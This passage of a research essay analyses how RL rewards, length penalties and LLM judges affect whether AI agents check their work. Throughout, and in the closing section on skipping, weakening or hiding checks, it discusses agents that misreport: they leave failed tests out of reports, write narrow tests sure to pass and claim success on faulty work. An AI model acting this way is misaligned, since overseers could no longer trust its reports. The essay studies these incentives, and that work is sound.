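Judges sometimes give credit despite clear evidence of failure. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 42 models on up to 233 tasks each and used fixed rules to flag suspicious positive scores from their judge. A second judge checked these scores against the record of the attempt and the files it produced. Across 9,218 attempts, this removed 143 scores that the evidence did not support, including some for attempts that ran out of time or produced no usable output.

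That is only 1.6% of the attempts, but it is not an estimate of m, because a program scored many of the tasks without a judge and the second judge saw only the cases that the rules had picked out. The errors were also concentrated among weaker agents. Small models running on local hardware accounted for 124 of the 143 cases, and in 86 of those the agent got stuck in a loop. Models accessed through commercial services, which include the most capable ones, accounted for the other 19. A false claim from a strong agent is more likely to come with work that looks finished.

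A judge with access to the evidence may still not rely on it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect the files an agent had left behind. On their own, the judges assessed 71% to 76% of attempts correctly. Brown and colleagues then added a note saying that an earlier reviewer had reached the opposite verdict. When the judge's original verdict was correct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed it in 11% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 38%, with the other two judges in between.

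In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and met the requirements, but then failed the attempt because a note said it had failed. In most of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges similarly found the right evidence and stated the right conclusion, then deferred to the note.

On four of the five sets of tasks, false reports of failure overturned a larger share of the correct verdicts they contradicted than false reports of success did. On the file-management tasks, for instance, the figures were 50% and 18%. The exception was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, where they were 21% and 36%.

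These notes were attributed to a reviewer, and judges may give less weight to what an agent says about itself. If judges do react to agents in the same lopsided way, an agent will lose more by reporting a problem than it would gain by announcing success. Such judges might also believe an agent that wrongly reports a problem, even after inspecting the work themselves.

### A failed check in the transcript

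Penalizing an agent for admitting failure doesn't necessarily discourage it from checking its work, since it can leave a failed test out of its report. A judge that reads the transcript discourages such an agent from checking only if the failed test itself lowers the score below what the same work would get untested.

The instructions a judge receives could raise or lower its scores. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, one prompt has the judge look for "any errors, inconsistencies, or failures in the execution". A judge could treat a failed test as one of these, although the benchmark does not measure whether judges do.

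*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses a judge to score unfinished attempts during a coding agent's training. When the agent is testing its work, the judge is prompted to consider whether the tests are relevant to the problem and, if they fail, whether the agent appears to understand why. Irrelevant tests, ignored failures and false success all score 0. Running some tests whose coverage of the fix is unclear scores 0.5. A judge that follows these instructions should give a higher score to an agent that responds sensibly when a relevant test fails than to one that ignores the failure. It would therefore reward much of the behaviour that, according to the checking argument, training should suppress.

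The closest existing experiment is about missing checks. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always follows the correct procedure. He then copied the agent's runs and added one fault to each copy. In some copies, the agent issues a refund without first running the required check that the customer is eligible, but its final reply to the customer stays the same.

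A judge that saw only the request and the reply could not tell these copies from the originals. Across four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, and it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Any estimate of m that comes only from faulty work can therefore be misleading, since a judge that rejects a lot of sound work will also seem to catch many faults.

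When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. When it was shown the steps but told to judge only the reply, it still flagged every refund made without the eligibility check. A judge that reads the transcript can therefore detect a missing check and lower the agent's score for it. In the earlier example, deducting more than 0.12 for not checking would make the check worthwhile again, even if the judge still deducted just as much for failed tests.

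This may not work as well elsewhere, because the judge had a written procedure that required the check, and few programming tasks specify which tests an agent must run. The judge was also poor at comparing the final reply with the evidence. When Mohammadi added invented promises to otherwise correct replies, the step-checking judge flagged them only 18% of the time. When a language model replaced the scripted agent, a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and the judge caught only 6 of those runs. In the other 7, the agent looked up the order and then stopped, but its reply sounded as if it had resolved the problem.

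Mohammadi removed checks. The argument about training also needs to know what happens when someone adds a check that fails. No published study appears to have made that comparison. It would start with faulty work and a report that claims success, and create several versions of the same transcript:

| Version | Failed test in the transcript | Final report | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
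| A | No | Claims success | The miss rate, m |
| B | Yes | Claims success | x for an agent that conceals the fault |
| C | Yes | Admits the fault | x for an agent that discloses it |

The drop from A to B would be the penalty for a visible failed test, and the change from B to C would be the effect of admitting it. A careful judge might well prefer C to B, because the report in B contradicts the transcript. A fourth version, in which the agent fixes the fault after the failed test, would show whether the judge still deducts for a corrected mistake. It would have to be compared with a transcript in which the work was sound from the start.

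Sound work also needs a comparison between a transcript with a passing test and one with no test. If judges give extra credit for a visible pass, an agent that usually gets its work right could gain from checking even when the judge penalizes failures harshly. Mohammadi's method would suit all of these comparisons. He changed one step of a run and replayed it in the simulated environment, so every result the judge saw was real.

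## Length penalties and compute budgets

A check also makes an attempt longer, and developers often deduct reward for length. The deduction is the same whatever the check finds, so it belongs in c, the cost term in the formula for the value of a check.

### Why developers penalise length

Reinforcement learning tends to make reasoning models write more. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a trillion-parameter model, found that answers kept getting longer unless something limited them. Doubling the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but hardly raised the reward.

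Long answers use more computing power and keep users waiting. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) describe two reasoning models that wrote over 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?", repeating the same steps. Much of the excess is checking. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that models often run checks that rarely change the result. Developers therefore have a reason to want fewer checks, regardless of how a failure looks to a grader.

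### Three reward formulas

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length T in each prompt and trained a model with the reward

C − α|T − n|.

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the length of the answer in tokens, and α is 0.0003. Being 1,000 tokens above or below the target lowers the reward by 0.3. An extra check therefore raises the reward while the answer is below its target, and only tokens beyond the target lower it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) and *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describe models trained with rewards of this kind.

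A second version treats T as a maximum. A right answer of exactly T tokens earns 0.5, and each token below T adds 0.0003, up to a total reward of 1. Wrong answers earn nothing at any length, so tokens spent on checking reduce the reward only for right answers.

The penalty in *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from the Chinese company ByteDance, applies only to very long answers. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the system adds

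- 0 if n is at most 16,384,
- −(n − 16,384)/4,096 if n is between 16,384 and 20,480,
- −1 if n is larger.

A check in the first 16,384 tokens is not penalized. After that, each token lowers the reward by 1/4,096, which is about 0.00012 when rewards are rescaled to between 0 and 1. *ReSPO* (2026) starts the same kind of penalty at 4,096 tokens. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) adapts the penalty to agents and lets the developer choose which resource to count.

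The third formula comes from the training of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It compares each answer with the shortest and longest answers to the same question:

B = 0.5 − (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min).

A right answer receives B, and a wrong answer receives B only if B is negative. The developers multiply the amount received by a weight and add the result to the ordinary reward. If all the answers have the same length, B is zero.

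Under this formula, the penalty for a check depends on the other attempts, and even a very short check is penalized heavily once the others have stopped checking. Suppose seven right answers take exactly 2,000 tokens each and an eighth adds a 50-token check. The eighth gets −0.5 and the others get +0.5, just as they would if the check had taken 5,000 tokens.

GRPO can magnify a small penalty in a similar way. If every attempt in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by the length penalty. Because the original algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a tiny penalty per token then gives the same advantages as a large one. This may help explain why Xiang and colleagues could halve the length of answers with a coefficient so small that 5,000 tokens lowered the reward by at most 0.0005. *DAPO* avoids the problem by discarding groups in which the attempts are all correct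 or all wrong.

### How long a worthwhile check can be

Suppose every token costs λ. A check of n tokens then raises expected reward only if

(1 − q)d[ρ + (1 − ρ)x − m] > λn.

The table applies this to the three graders from the earlier example, in which half of the work is sound, a check finds 60% of faults, and the agent repairs half of the faults found. The first penalty rate is the one Aggarwal and Welleck used. They trained on mathematics problems with a maximum of about 4,000 tokens per attempt, and agents' attempts can be far longer, so the last column uses a rate at which 100,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.1.

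| What the grader does | Gain from a free check | Longest worthwhile check at λ = 0.0003 | Longest worthwhile check at λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the final state | +0.135 | 450 tokens | 135,000 tokens |
| Reads the report | +0.015 | 50 tokens | 15,000 tokens |
| Reads the transcript | −0.09 | None | None |

With the first two graders, a lower length penalty makes longer checks worthwhile. With the grader that reads the transcript, no check is worthwhile even when the penalty is zero, because finding a fault itself lowers the expected reward. This is the difference between a length penalty and an aversion to discovery. A length penalty discourages long work of every kind, including planning and repairs. Setting it to zero ends its effect on checking but would not remove an aversion to discovery.

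The two can still reinforce each other. Finding a fault usually leads to more work, and the length penalty applies to that work too. The agent finds a fault 30% of the time, so if a check takes 200 tokens and an attempted repair takes 2,000, checking uses 800 tokens on average. At the higher penalty rate, this lowers the reward by 0.24, which is more than the 0.135 the agent gains under the grader that tests the final state. The agent could avoid the penalty for the repair by leaving the fault alone, but then it would gain nothing from the check.

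Length penalties also discourage checking more in better agents. If 90% of the work is sound and the grader tests the final state, a check has to fit within 90 tokens at the higher penalty rate, instead of 450.

### What happens to verification

Xiang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model with a length penalty that was larger for problems the model usually solved. They counted phrases associated with different kinds of reasoning. Average answer length fell to 49% of its original value, but verification phrases such as "check" and "confirm" fell to 34%, from 7.1 to 2.4 per answer. Backtracking phrases such as "wait" fell from 34.9 to 13.3. Planning phrases fell to 45%, roughly in line with length.

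Other methods of shortening answers have had similar effects. In *PACE* (2026), a language model labelled each step of another model's reasoning on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. During training, the share of steps spent on verification fell from 14.0% to 9.8%, while the share that advanced the solution rose from 61.5% to 72.5%. *ConPress* (2026) shortened answers without a length penalty and found that verification became rarer even per 100 words, while planning held steady. It cut reasoning after the solution more than reasoning before it. The reward in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalises reflection directly, as well as length.

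These results may mean that most of the lost checks were redundant. *PACE* takes this view, and an example in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) supports it. On one AIME problem, a model reached the right answer and then verified it seven times. After training, one version made only two or three of these checks and another made none.

The other reading is that useful checks disappear too, because a token penalty applies to useful and useless checks alike. Accuracy on hard problems provides some evidence for this. *Correct, Concise and Complete* trained Qwen3-8B under several length limits and tested it on MATH-500, which has mostly easier problems, and on AIME 2025.

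| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 93.6% | 4,837 | 68.5% | 17,402 |
| Cut-off at 16,000 tokens | 94.0% | 4,388 | 67.0% | 15,707 |
| Cut-off lowered from 8,000 to 4,000 | 93.4% | 2,703 | 55.5% | 10,770 |
| Rising penalty near a maximum, as in *DAPO* | 93.4% | 3,129 | 58.9% | 11,944 |
| Penalty relative to the group, as for Kimi k1.5 | 92.2% | 1,734 | 50.2% | 7,475 |
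| Penalty only after the first right answer | 94.0% | 3,098 | 63.9% | 13,017 |

On the easier problems, even the harshest penalty lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points while removing almost two thirds of the tokens. On AIME, the same penalty lowered accuracy by 18.3 points. Some of what it removed must have been useful, but the removed tokens included derivations and alternative approaches as well as checks, so the figures do not show how much of the drop came from checking less.

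Length penalties do less harm when they vary with the step or the problem. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every step badly reduced accuracy on AIME, while a penalty aimed at unimportant steps shortened the reasoning without that loss. *ExpThink* (2026) adjusts the pressure to shorten reasoning according to how often the model solves each problem. It cut the average number of reasoning steps from 218 to 81, and accuracy on the second-hardest level of MATH-500 rose by 6.3 points.

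Xiang and colleagues' adaptive penalty also seemed to do no harm on hard problems. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 81% to 80% on MATH-500 and rose from 22% to 24% on AIME. However, the test stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens, and the original model's AIME answers averaged 3,906. The limit probably cut off many of them before they reached a conclusion, which would have made the shorter answers look better.

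The last row of the table comes closest to penalising only redundant checks. For a right answer, the deduction is the share of tokens that come after the right answer first appears. A check that leads from a wrong answer to the right one costs nothing. But the model doesn't know whether its first answer is right when it decides whether to check. Suppose it has an answer after 2,000 tokens and could run a 500-token check. If the answer is right, the check costs 0.2. With the detection and repair rates used above and a grader that misses nothing, the check is worth

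0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.05

if first answers are right half the time, but

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.15

if they are right 90% of the time. A check that finds nothing looks redundant afterwards, even if it was worth running given what the model knew.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns models rereading their own mathematics. An agent that runs a program or opens a web page gets new information, so its checks may be more useful per token. They may also incur a larger penalty if the developer penalizes tool calls or the text that tools return.

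### Truncation, discounting and short episodes

An agent can face pressure to stop early even without an explicit penalty on tokens. Training software usually cuts off an attempt at a maximum length and often scores the unfinished attempt as a failure. *DAPO* points out that this can punish sound reasoning just for being long. Leaving truncated answers out of the update raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) instead scores answers over the limit −1, lower than wrong answers.

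Near the limit, a check puts the whole reward at risk because the agent may run out of room. Suppose the check itself carries no penalty, but running out earns a reward of zero. With the grader that tests the final state, the check is worthwhile if the chance of running out is below about 20%. With the grader that reads the report, the chance must be below 1.6%. If running out earns −1 instead of zero, the 20% threshold falls to 8%. The risk is smaller if the agent has already saved its work and the grader still tests the saved files.

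Discounting the reward for each step works more gradually. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Sin and colleagues used, a check could take up to 219 steps and still raise the agent's expected reward under the grader that tests the final state. With a factor of 0.99, it could take only 21 steps.

Short training episodes can have a stronger effect. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a web-browsing agent on simulated websites with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps per attempt. Most tasks needed about six steps. The training reinforced only successful attempts, so if an agent needed a sixth step to confirm its result, the five-step limit kept that attempt out of the training data. The agent trained with the five-step limit improved quickly and then got worse. In tests that allowed 30 steps, it often stopped too early.

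In a larger experiment on real websites, an agent with a 10-step limit used fewer and fewer steps as training went on. An agent with a 30-step limit from the start wandered aimlessly and succeeded on 45.2% of tasks, down from 55.8% before training. Raising the limit gradually from 10 to 30 steps produced the highest success rate, 64.8%.

Shen and colleagues also tested how early stopping affects success. When an untrained agent declared a task complete, they prompted it to think again. It changed its action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%. Prompting it repeatedly could backfire, because the agent sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

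These experiments measured the number of steps and actions such as searching and going back, but not how often the agents tested finished work. In one case, an agent trained with the gradually rising limit was asked for a code repository from 2022. It found one from 2021, noted that the repository did not meet the criteria and submitted it anyway, so the failure was not caused by having too few steps to notice the mistake.

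Trained models also leave budgets unused. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult questions that required web searches. The model averaged 13.8 searches with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. It stopped early because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. Showing it the remaining budget after each tool call raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6% under the same limit.

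Training on short episodes could produce this pattern, but Liu and colleagues did not examine how the model had been trained. Models also do not seem to adjust their behavior carefully to stated costs. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), models told the price of a tool and their remaining budget did not reliably make fewer calls as the price rose. Stopping early may therefore be a habit that persists after the limits that produced it are gone.

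### When the algorithm favours longer failures

GRPO can also have the opposite effect. The original version averages over the tokens in each attempt, so the longer the attempt, the less each token counts. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5, each token receives −0.0005 when the answer is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.000125 when it is 4,000 tokens long. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that this favours longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the right ones. Futile checks at the end of a failed attempt can survive training because they dilute the penalty on each token.

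Removing both this division and the division by the standard deviation made wrong answers substantially shorter. The same bias appeared in all five public PPO implementations examined in the paper. Some of the growth in reflection that researchers have credited to outcome rewards may come from this bias.

The net effect depends on the algorithm. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the two tendencies roughly balance in GRPO. In GSPO, a related algorithm, correct answers dominate the updates and responses tend to shrink. *Ring-Zero* attributes continued growth to a different averaging method that gives longer answers more weight. A model may therefore start checking its work more or less often because of how the algorithm averages tokens, even if the rewards have not changed.

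### Telling cost from aversion

In the mathematics experiments, graders compared only the final answer with a key, so a visible mistake in the reasoning could not lower the score. Verification still fell faster than response length. Training can therefore reduce checking without making an agent averse to finding faults, so less checking after training is not enough to show such an aversion.

The kind of check an agent drops is better evidence of what the reward discourages. If the reward discourages length, the agent should drop long checks first and keep short ones, even those likely to fail. If it discourages finding errors, the agent should avoid a one-line test that is likely to fail but may still run a long series of tests that are likely to pass.

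Greenblatt's agents wrote narrow unit tests that were almost sure to pass. A pure length penalty does not easily explain why they spent tokens on tests that could reveal so little. But pressure to save time and tokens could still explain why they chose these tests over end-to-end tests, which can require an agent to start several programs, wait for them and interpret a lot of output.

Developers could tell these two causes apart by training copies of the agent with λ set to zero and test runs exempt from the step and context limits. If the copies ran end-to-end tests, the length penalty or the limits would be the likely reason the original agent had avoided them. If the copies still avoided tests that were likely to fail, the grader's response to a failed test would be a more plausible cause.

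## Why agents trained on tested outcomes do check

In the best-known case of a model rewarded only for correct answers, the model seemed to check its work more as training went on. If rewards for results taught models to avoid checking, it should have checked less. Researchers who examined ten working agents in 2026 also found that the agents almost always tested a finished solution before stopping.

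### Self-checking under rewards for correct answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two parts. One was for a correct answer, which a program checked by comparing it with a key or by running code against tests. The other was for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

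Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers also counted ten words that often signal second thoughts, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count rose five- to sevenfold. The model hardly used "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. In one transcript, the model stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back over its steps.

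The formula for the value of a check shows how such a reward could encourage checking. If the grader misses almost no wrong answers, m and x are both close to 0. A check that carries no penalty is then worth about (1 − q)dρ, the chance that it finds a mistake and the model corrects it.

Word counts are a crude measure of checking, though. The list includes "but" and "however", and the model's answers grew much longer, so a higher count doesn't mean checks took up a larger share of the reasoning. The spike in "wait" also came around step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer. Some of the growth may come from GRPO's bias towards longer wrong answers.

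*Ring-Zero* reports that its much larger model also began to verify its own work without any human-written examples. The reward was again not the only influence, because the averaging method favoured long answers and the developers raised the maximum length in steps from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

### What a model needs before training starts

The same reward does not produce checking in every model. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and had identical training, but the Qwen model reached about 60% accuracy and the Llama model about 30%.

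As Qwen improved, it verified its work and backtracked (abandoned an approach that wasn't working) more often. Its base model already did both far more often than Llama's. To test whether this difference mattered, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that showed chosen behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better.

The model did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, provided they showed the same behaviours. With examples padded to the same length with meaningless tokens, it scored about 30% to 35%. When the examples contained several behaviours at once, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers increased backtracking and verification but reduced setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

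Gandhi and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts. This agrees with the GRPO update formula, which gives no push towards checking if the model never checks.

Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the right one. Counting verification phrases would make this look like less checking, although the model was still comparing its results with the target. The same problem could affect the experiments on length penalties that counted such phrases.

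Countdown answers are also unusually easy to check. One calculation shows whether an answer is right, so a check is short and almost never misses a mistake. An end-to-end test of a large program takes far more work and can still miss faults.

### Inherited habits

DeepSeek's account suggests that reinforcement learning created the reflection. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* disputes this. It reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model, given 500 mathematics questions, already wrote things like "wait" and "verify the problem". DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often, but was not necessarily more accurate when it did.

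*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning to a base model that hardly used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word became at all common in only one case. Of 14 similar base models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning instead, 13 picked it up.

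Reinforcement learning could increase the habit where it already existed. In OLMo-3, an open model, use of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 times per thousand tokens during a middle stage of training whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. But a different training recipe applied to the same base model did not raise the rate. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" 7.5 times per thousand tokens. Reinforcement learning then eliminated the word, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

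A model can check its work without writing "wait", so these rates are weak evidence of how often it checks. Kou and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring checking. They gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

| | After an inserted error | After correct steps |
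|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The trained model reacted to real errors much more often and raised only slightly more false alarms. Compared with the word counts, this is better evidence that a reward for correct answers can make a model more alert to mistakes. However, it comes from a single training run and covers only simple arithmetic errors.

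*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that as models get better at producing answers, they also get better at judging final answers but can get worse at judging a full chain of reasoning. The models trained on interactive tasks with many turns were particularly good at judging full chains of reasoning.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes them more likely to use the ones they have, and the origin of checking is part of that dispute. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) reviews evidence for both views. Base models often match trained models when both get the same number of attempts, but some long training runs have reached solutions that repeated sampling from the base model did not. *Ring-Zero* suggests that training starts with a phase of discovery, followed by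 a longer phase of refinement.

Where an agent's habit of checking came from matters less to this argument than how training changes it. A reward that makes the agent check more often favours checking, even if the agent already had the habit before that training.

### Checks that change nothing

Much of this reflection has little effect on the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 attempts per model. They used a language model to mark each point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

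Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of each model's tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on the easier problems, where they had less to correct.

Checks can be useful even if they rarely correct an answer, because most will confirm the answer when most first answers are right. As long as tokens carry no penalty, training can reinforce the habit of checking even for a gain of 1.4 points. Kang and colleagues also counted only checks made after a complete answer, so they treated any mistake the model caught earlier as part of its first try. But some checks failed by confirming wrong answers.

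Another of their experiments separates the habit of reflecting from the ability to correct mistakes. They fine-tuned two models on reasoning that stopped after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, using the same total amount of training text each time. The models trained on the most reflection were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least, but 3.75 points of this came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. A model can evidently learn to look as though it is checking without getting much better at finding its mistakes.

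d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for moments when a model changed its strategy partway through. They collected more than a million attempts at mathematics problems, crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles, sampling small Qwen and Llama models at regular points during training with GRPO. Only about 6.31% of attempts contained such a change. The share did not grow with training, and attempts with a change were usually less accurate.

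That may be because models change strategy when a problem is hard. The training also achieved little, raising the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics from 31% to 35%, so it is weak evidence of what successful training does. The results also depend on GPT-4o's labels, which agreed well with human labels on the mathematics problems, but Kou and colleagues found that such labels can reverse a trend. In their small audit of OLMo-3, one judge's labels showed the rate of revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9% over training, while human labels showed it rising from 1.3% to 15.9%.

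The models in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study also missed opportunities to check. Prompting a model to reconsider when it was most uncertain raised its accuracy on one set of mathematics problems by 8.41 points.

### Ten agents and their first complete solutions

An agent can run its program and see what happens, which gives it new evidence that a model can't get by rereading its mathematics. Luo and colleagues studied ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands into a terminal. Each agent attempted every task three times.

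The final score alone cannot show whether a check helped, because the agent may have changed its work after the check. Luo and colleagues therefore looked for the point in each attempt when the agent first had a complete solution it could have submitted. Three language models read each transcript without seeing the score and voted on which tool call completed the solution. All three chose the same call in 74% of cases, and at least two usually did.

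The researchers then opened a fresh copy of the environment, replayed the agent's commands up to that tool call and ran the benchmark's own tests on the result. This worked in 98% of replays. They now knew whether the solution had been correct when the agent began to check it, what the checks had shown and whether the final version was correct.

In one attempt, an agent had to complete a proof that the order of two numbers does not affect their sum, using the proof checker Coq. Its first complete proof contained an error. The agent compiled the file, read the error message, rewrote the faulty step and compiled again. The proof passed, and the agent stopped.

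Agents ran some kind of check in 99.53% of the attempts that produced a complete solution, and the agent that checked least did so in 98.05%. The checks exposed 61.43% of the faulty solutions, and the agents repaired 49.36% of those. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one, and the gains for individual agents ranged from 14.6 to 36.5 points.

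| Model | Correct first solutions | Faulty solutions exposed | Exposed solutions repaired | Correct final solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 55% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 68% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 49% | 57% |

The strongest agents exposed a smaller share of their own faults than the weakest one, perhaps because the faults they left were harder to see. But they were much better at repairing faults. Across the ten agents, repair rate correlated with final accuracy at 0.98.

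When a solution failed the agent's own check, it was faulty 92.65% of the time. A pass was much less reliable, since only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct, compared with 32% of first solutions overall.

Luo and colleagues then tried to teach three Qwen models to check better. Each model produced a first solution, and a stronger model took over to test and repair it. They fine-tuned each Qwen model on the stronger model's part of the successful attempts. Accuracy rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points, although all three models had already been checking more than 99% of the time. Some of the improvement came from better first solutions, but somewhat more came from what the models did afterwards.

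### Whether the software prompted the checks

All ten agents ran in Terminus-2, a scaffold, which is the software that connects a model to its tools. According to the paper's appendix, the scaffold's basic instructions do not include verifying the solution, running tests or inspecting files before submitting. If they did, we could learn little about the models from the 99.53%. At each turn, the model writes an analysis, a plan and a list of commands, and no separate component runs checks on its behalf.

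Luo and colleagues conclude that the scaffold, Terminus-2, is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although a different one might change how often agents check. Terminus-2 requires a model to write an analysis at every turn, which may encourage it to look at its results. The instructions for labelling the transcripts also mention "confirmation prompts", which did not count as checks. If the scaffold asked agents to confirm that they had finished, that may have led some of them to check.

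The definition of a check was also broad, covering any command that gathered evidence about at least one requirement, even one that only listed a folder to see whether a file existed. Unexpected output counted as exposing a fault even if the agent did not notice it at first. The 99.53% figure therefore shows that these agents rarely stopped without examining their work in some way, which is compatible with Greenblatt's complaint that agents wrote narrow tests that were almost sure to pass.

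The tasks differ too. A program can test the result of every terminal task, but it often could not test the work that Greenblatt set. Agents could be diligent on one kind of task and careless on the other.

### What these checks would earn

The measured rates can go straight into the formula. Take q = 0.319, d = 0.614 and ρ = 0.494, and suppose that the grader tests the final state and misses 10% of faults, so that m and x are both 0.1. A free check is then worth

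0.681 × 0.614 × 0.494 × 0.9 ≈ +0.19.

All of this comes from repairs. Checking would pay unless it took more than 0.19 off the reward in other ways.

False alarms would not change the conclusion. At most about 10% of correct solutions failed the agent's own check. Even if the agent had then broken every one of these solutions, the average reward would have fallen by only about 0.03.

With a grader that never misses a fault, the formula gives a gain of 21 percentage points, somewhat less than the 25.4 points the agents actually gained. The detection rate covers only checks made before the first repair, so the difference probably comes largely from faults the agents found later.

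This calculation is only an illustration, because the rewards used to train these agents are not public. Luo and colleagues also observed the agents only after training. The agents may have learned to check from examples, as most models learned to write "wait", and a reward may then have preserved the habit or just not removed it.

### The same agents under a weaker grader

Suppose instead that the agents face the transcript-reading grader from the earlier example, with m = 0.9 and x = 0.2. With the same average rates, a free check is now worth −0.13. It is worth −0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B, which repairs few of its faults, but only −0.02 for GPT-5.5. An agent loses much less by checking if it can repair most of the faults it finds.

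The evidence refutes the broad claim that outcome rewards inherently discourage checking. Rewards for correct answers increased verification in the Countdown models and made OLMo-3 more responsive to errors. But the graders in these experiments rarely accepted wrong answers, and models did not lose reward for showing mistakes they later corrected. The results therefore do not rule out the narrower claim that graders which miss faults can discourage checking.

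A grader can also get worse during training. *Soft-SVeRL* describes how a model whose own verdicts set its reward may begin to approve almost every response, good or bad. In the formula, m then approaches 1. The model tends to be overconfident about the kind of response it finds easiest to write, and grading more leniently raises its reward just as doing better work does.

Even with a reliable grader, a model that checks more may become less likely to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Tu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on the same base, on factual questions. The number left unanswered fell from 480 to 81, while accuracy on the questions both models attempted rose from 27.5% to 34.6%. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on another model's reasoning also cut unanswered questions, from 2,492 to 76, with almost no change in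 accuracy, so reinforcement learning need not be the cause.

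## Skipping a check, weakening it or hiding its result

Luo and colleagues found that nearly all the terminal agents they observed ran some kind of check, but their count included commands that only confirmed that a file existed. An agent can therefore cite a check without having tested its work thoroughly. It can also run a thorough test and leave the failure out of its report. Either way, it may claim to have completed the task, just as an agent that never checked might.

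### Four policies

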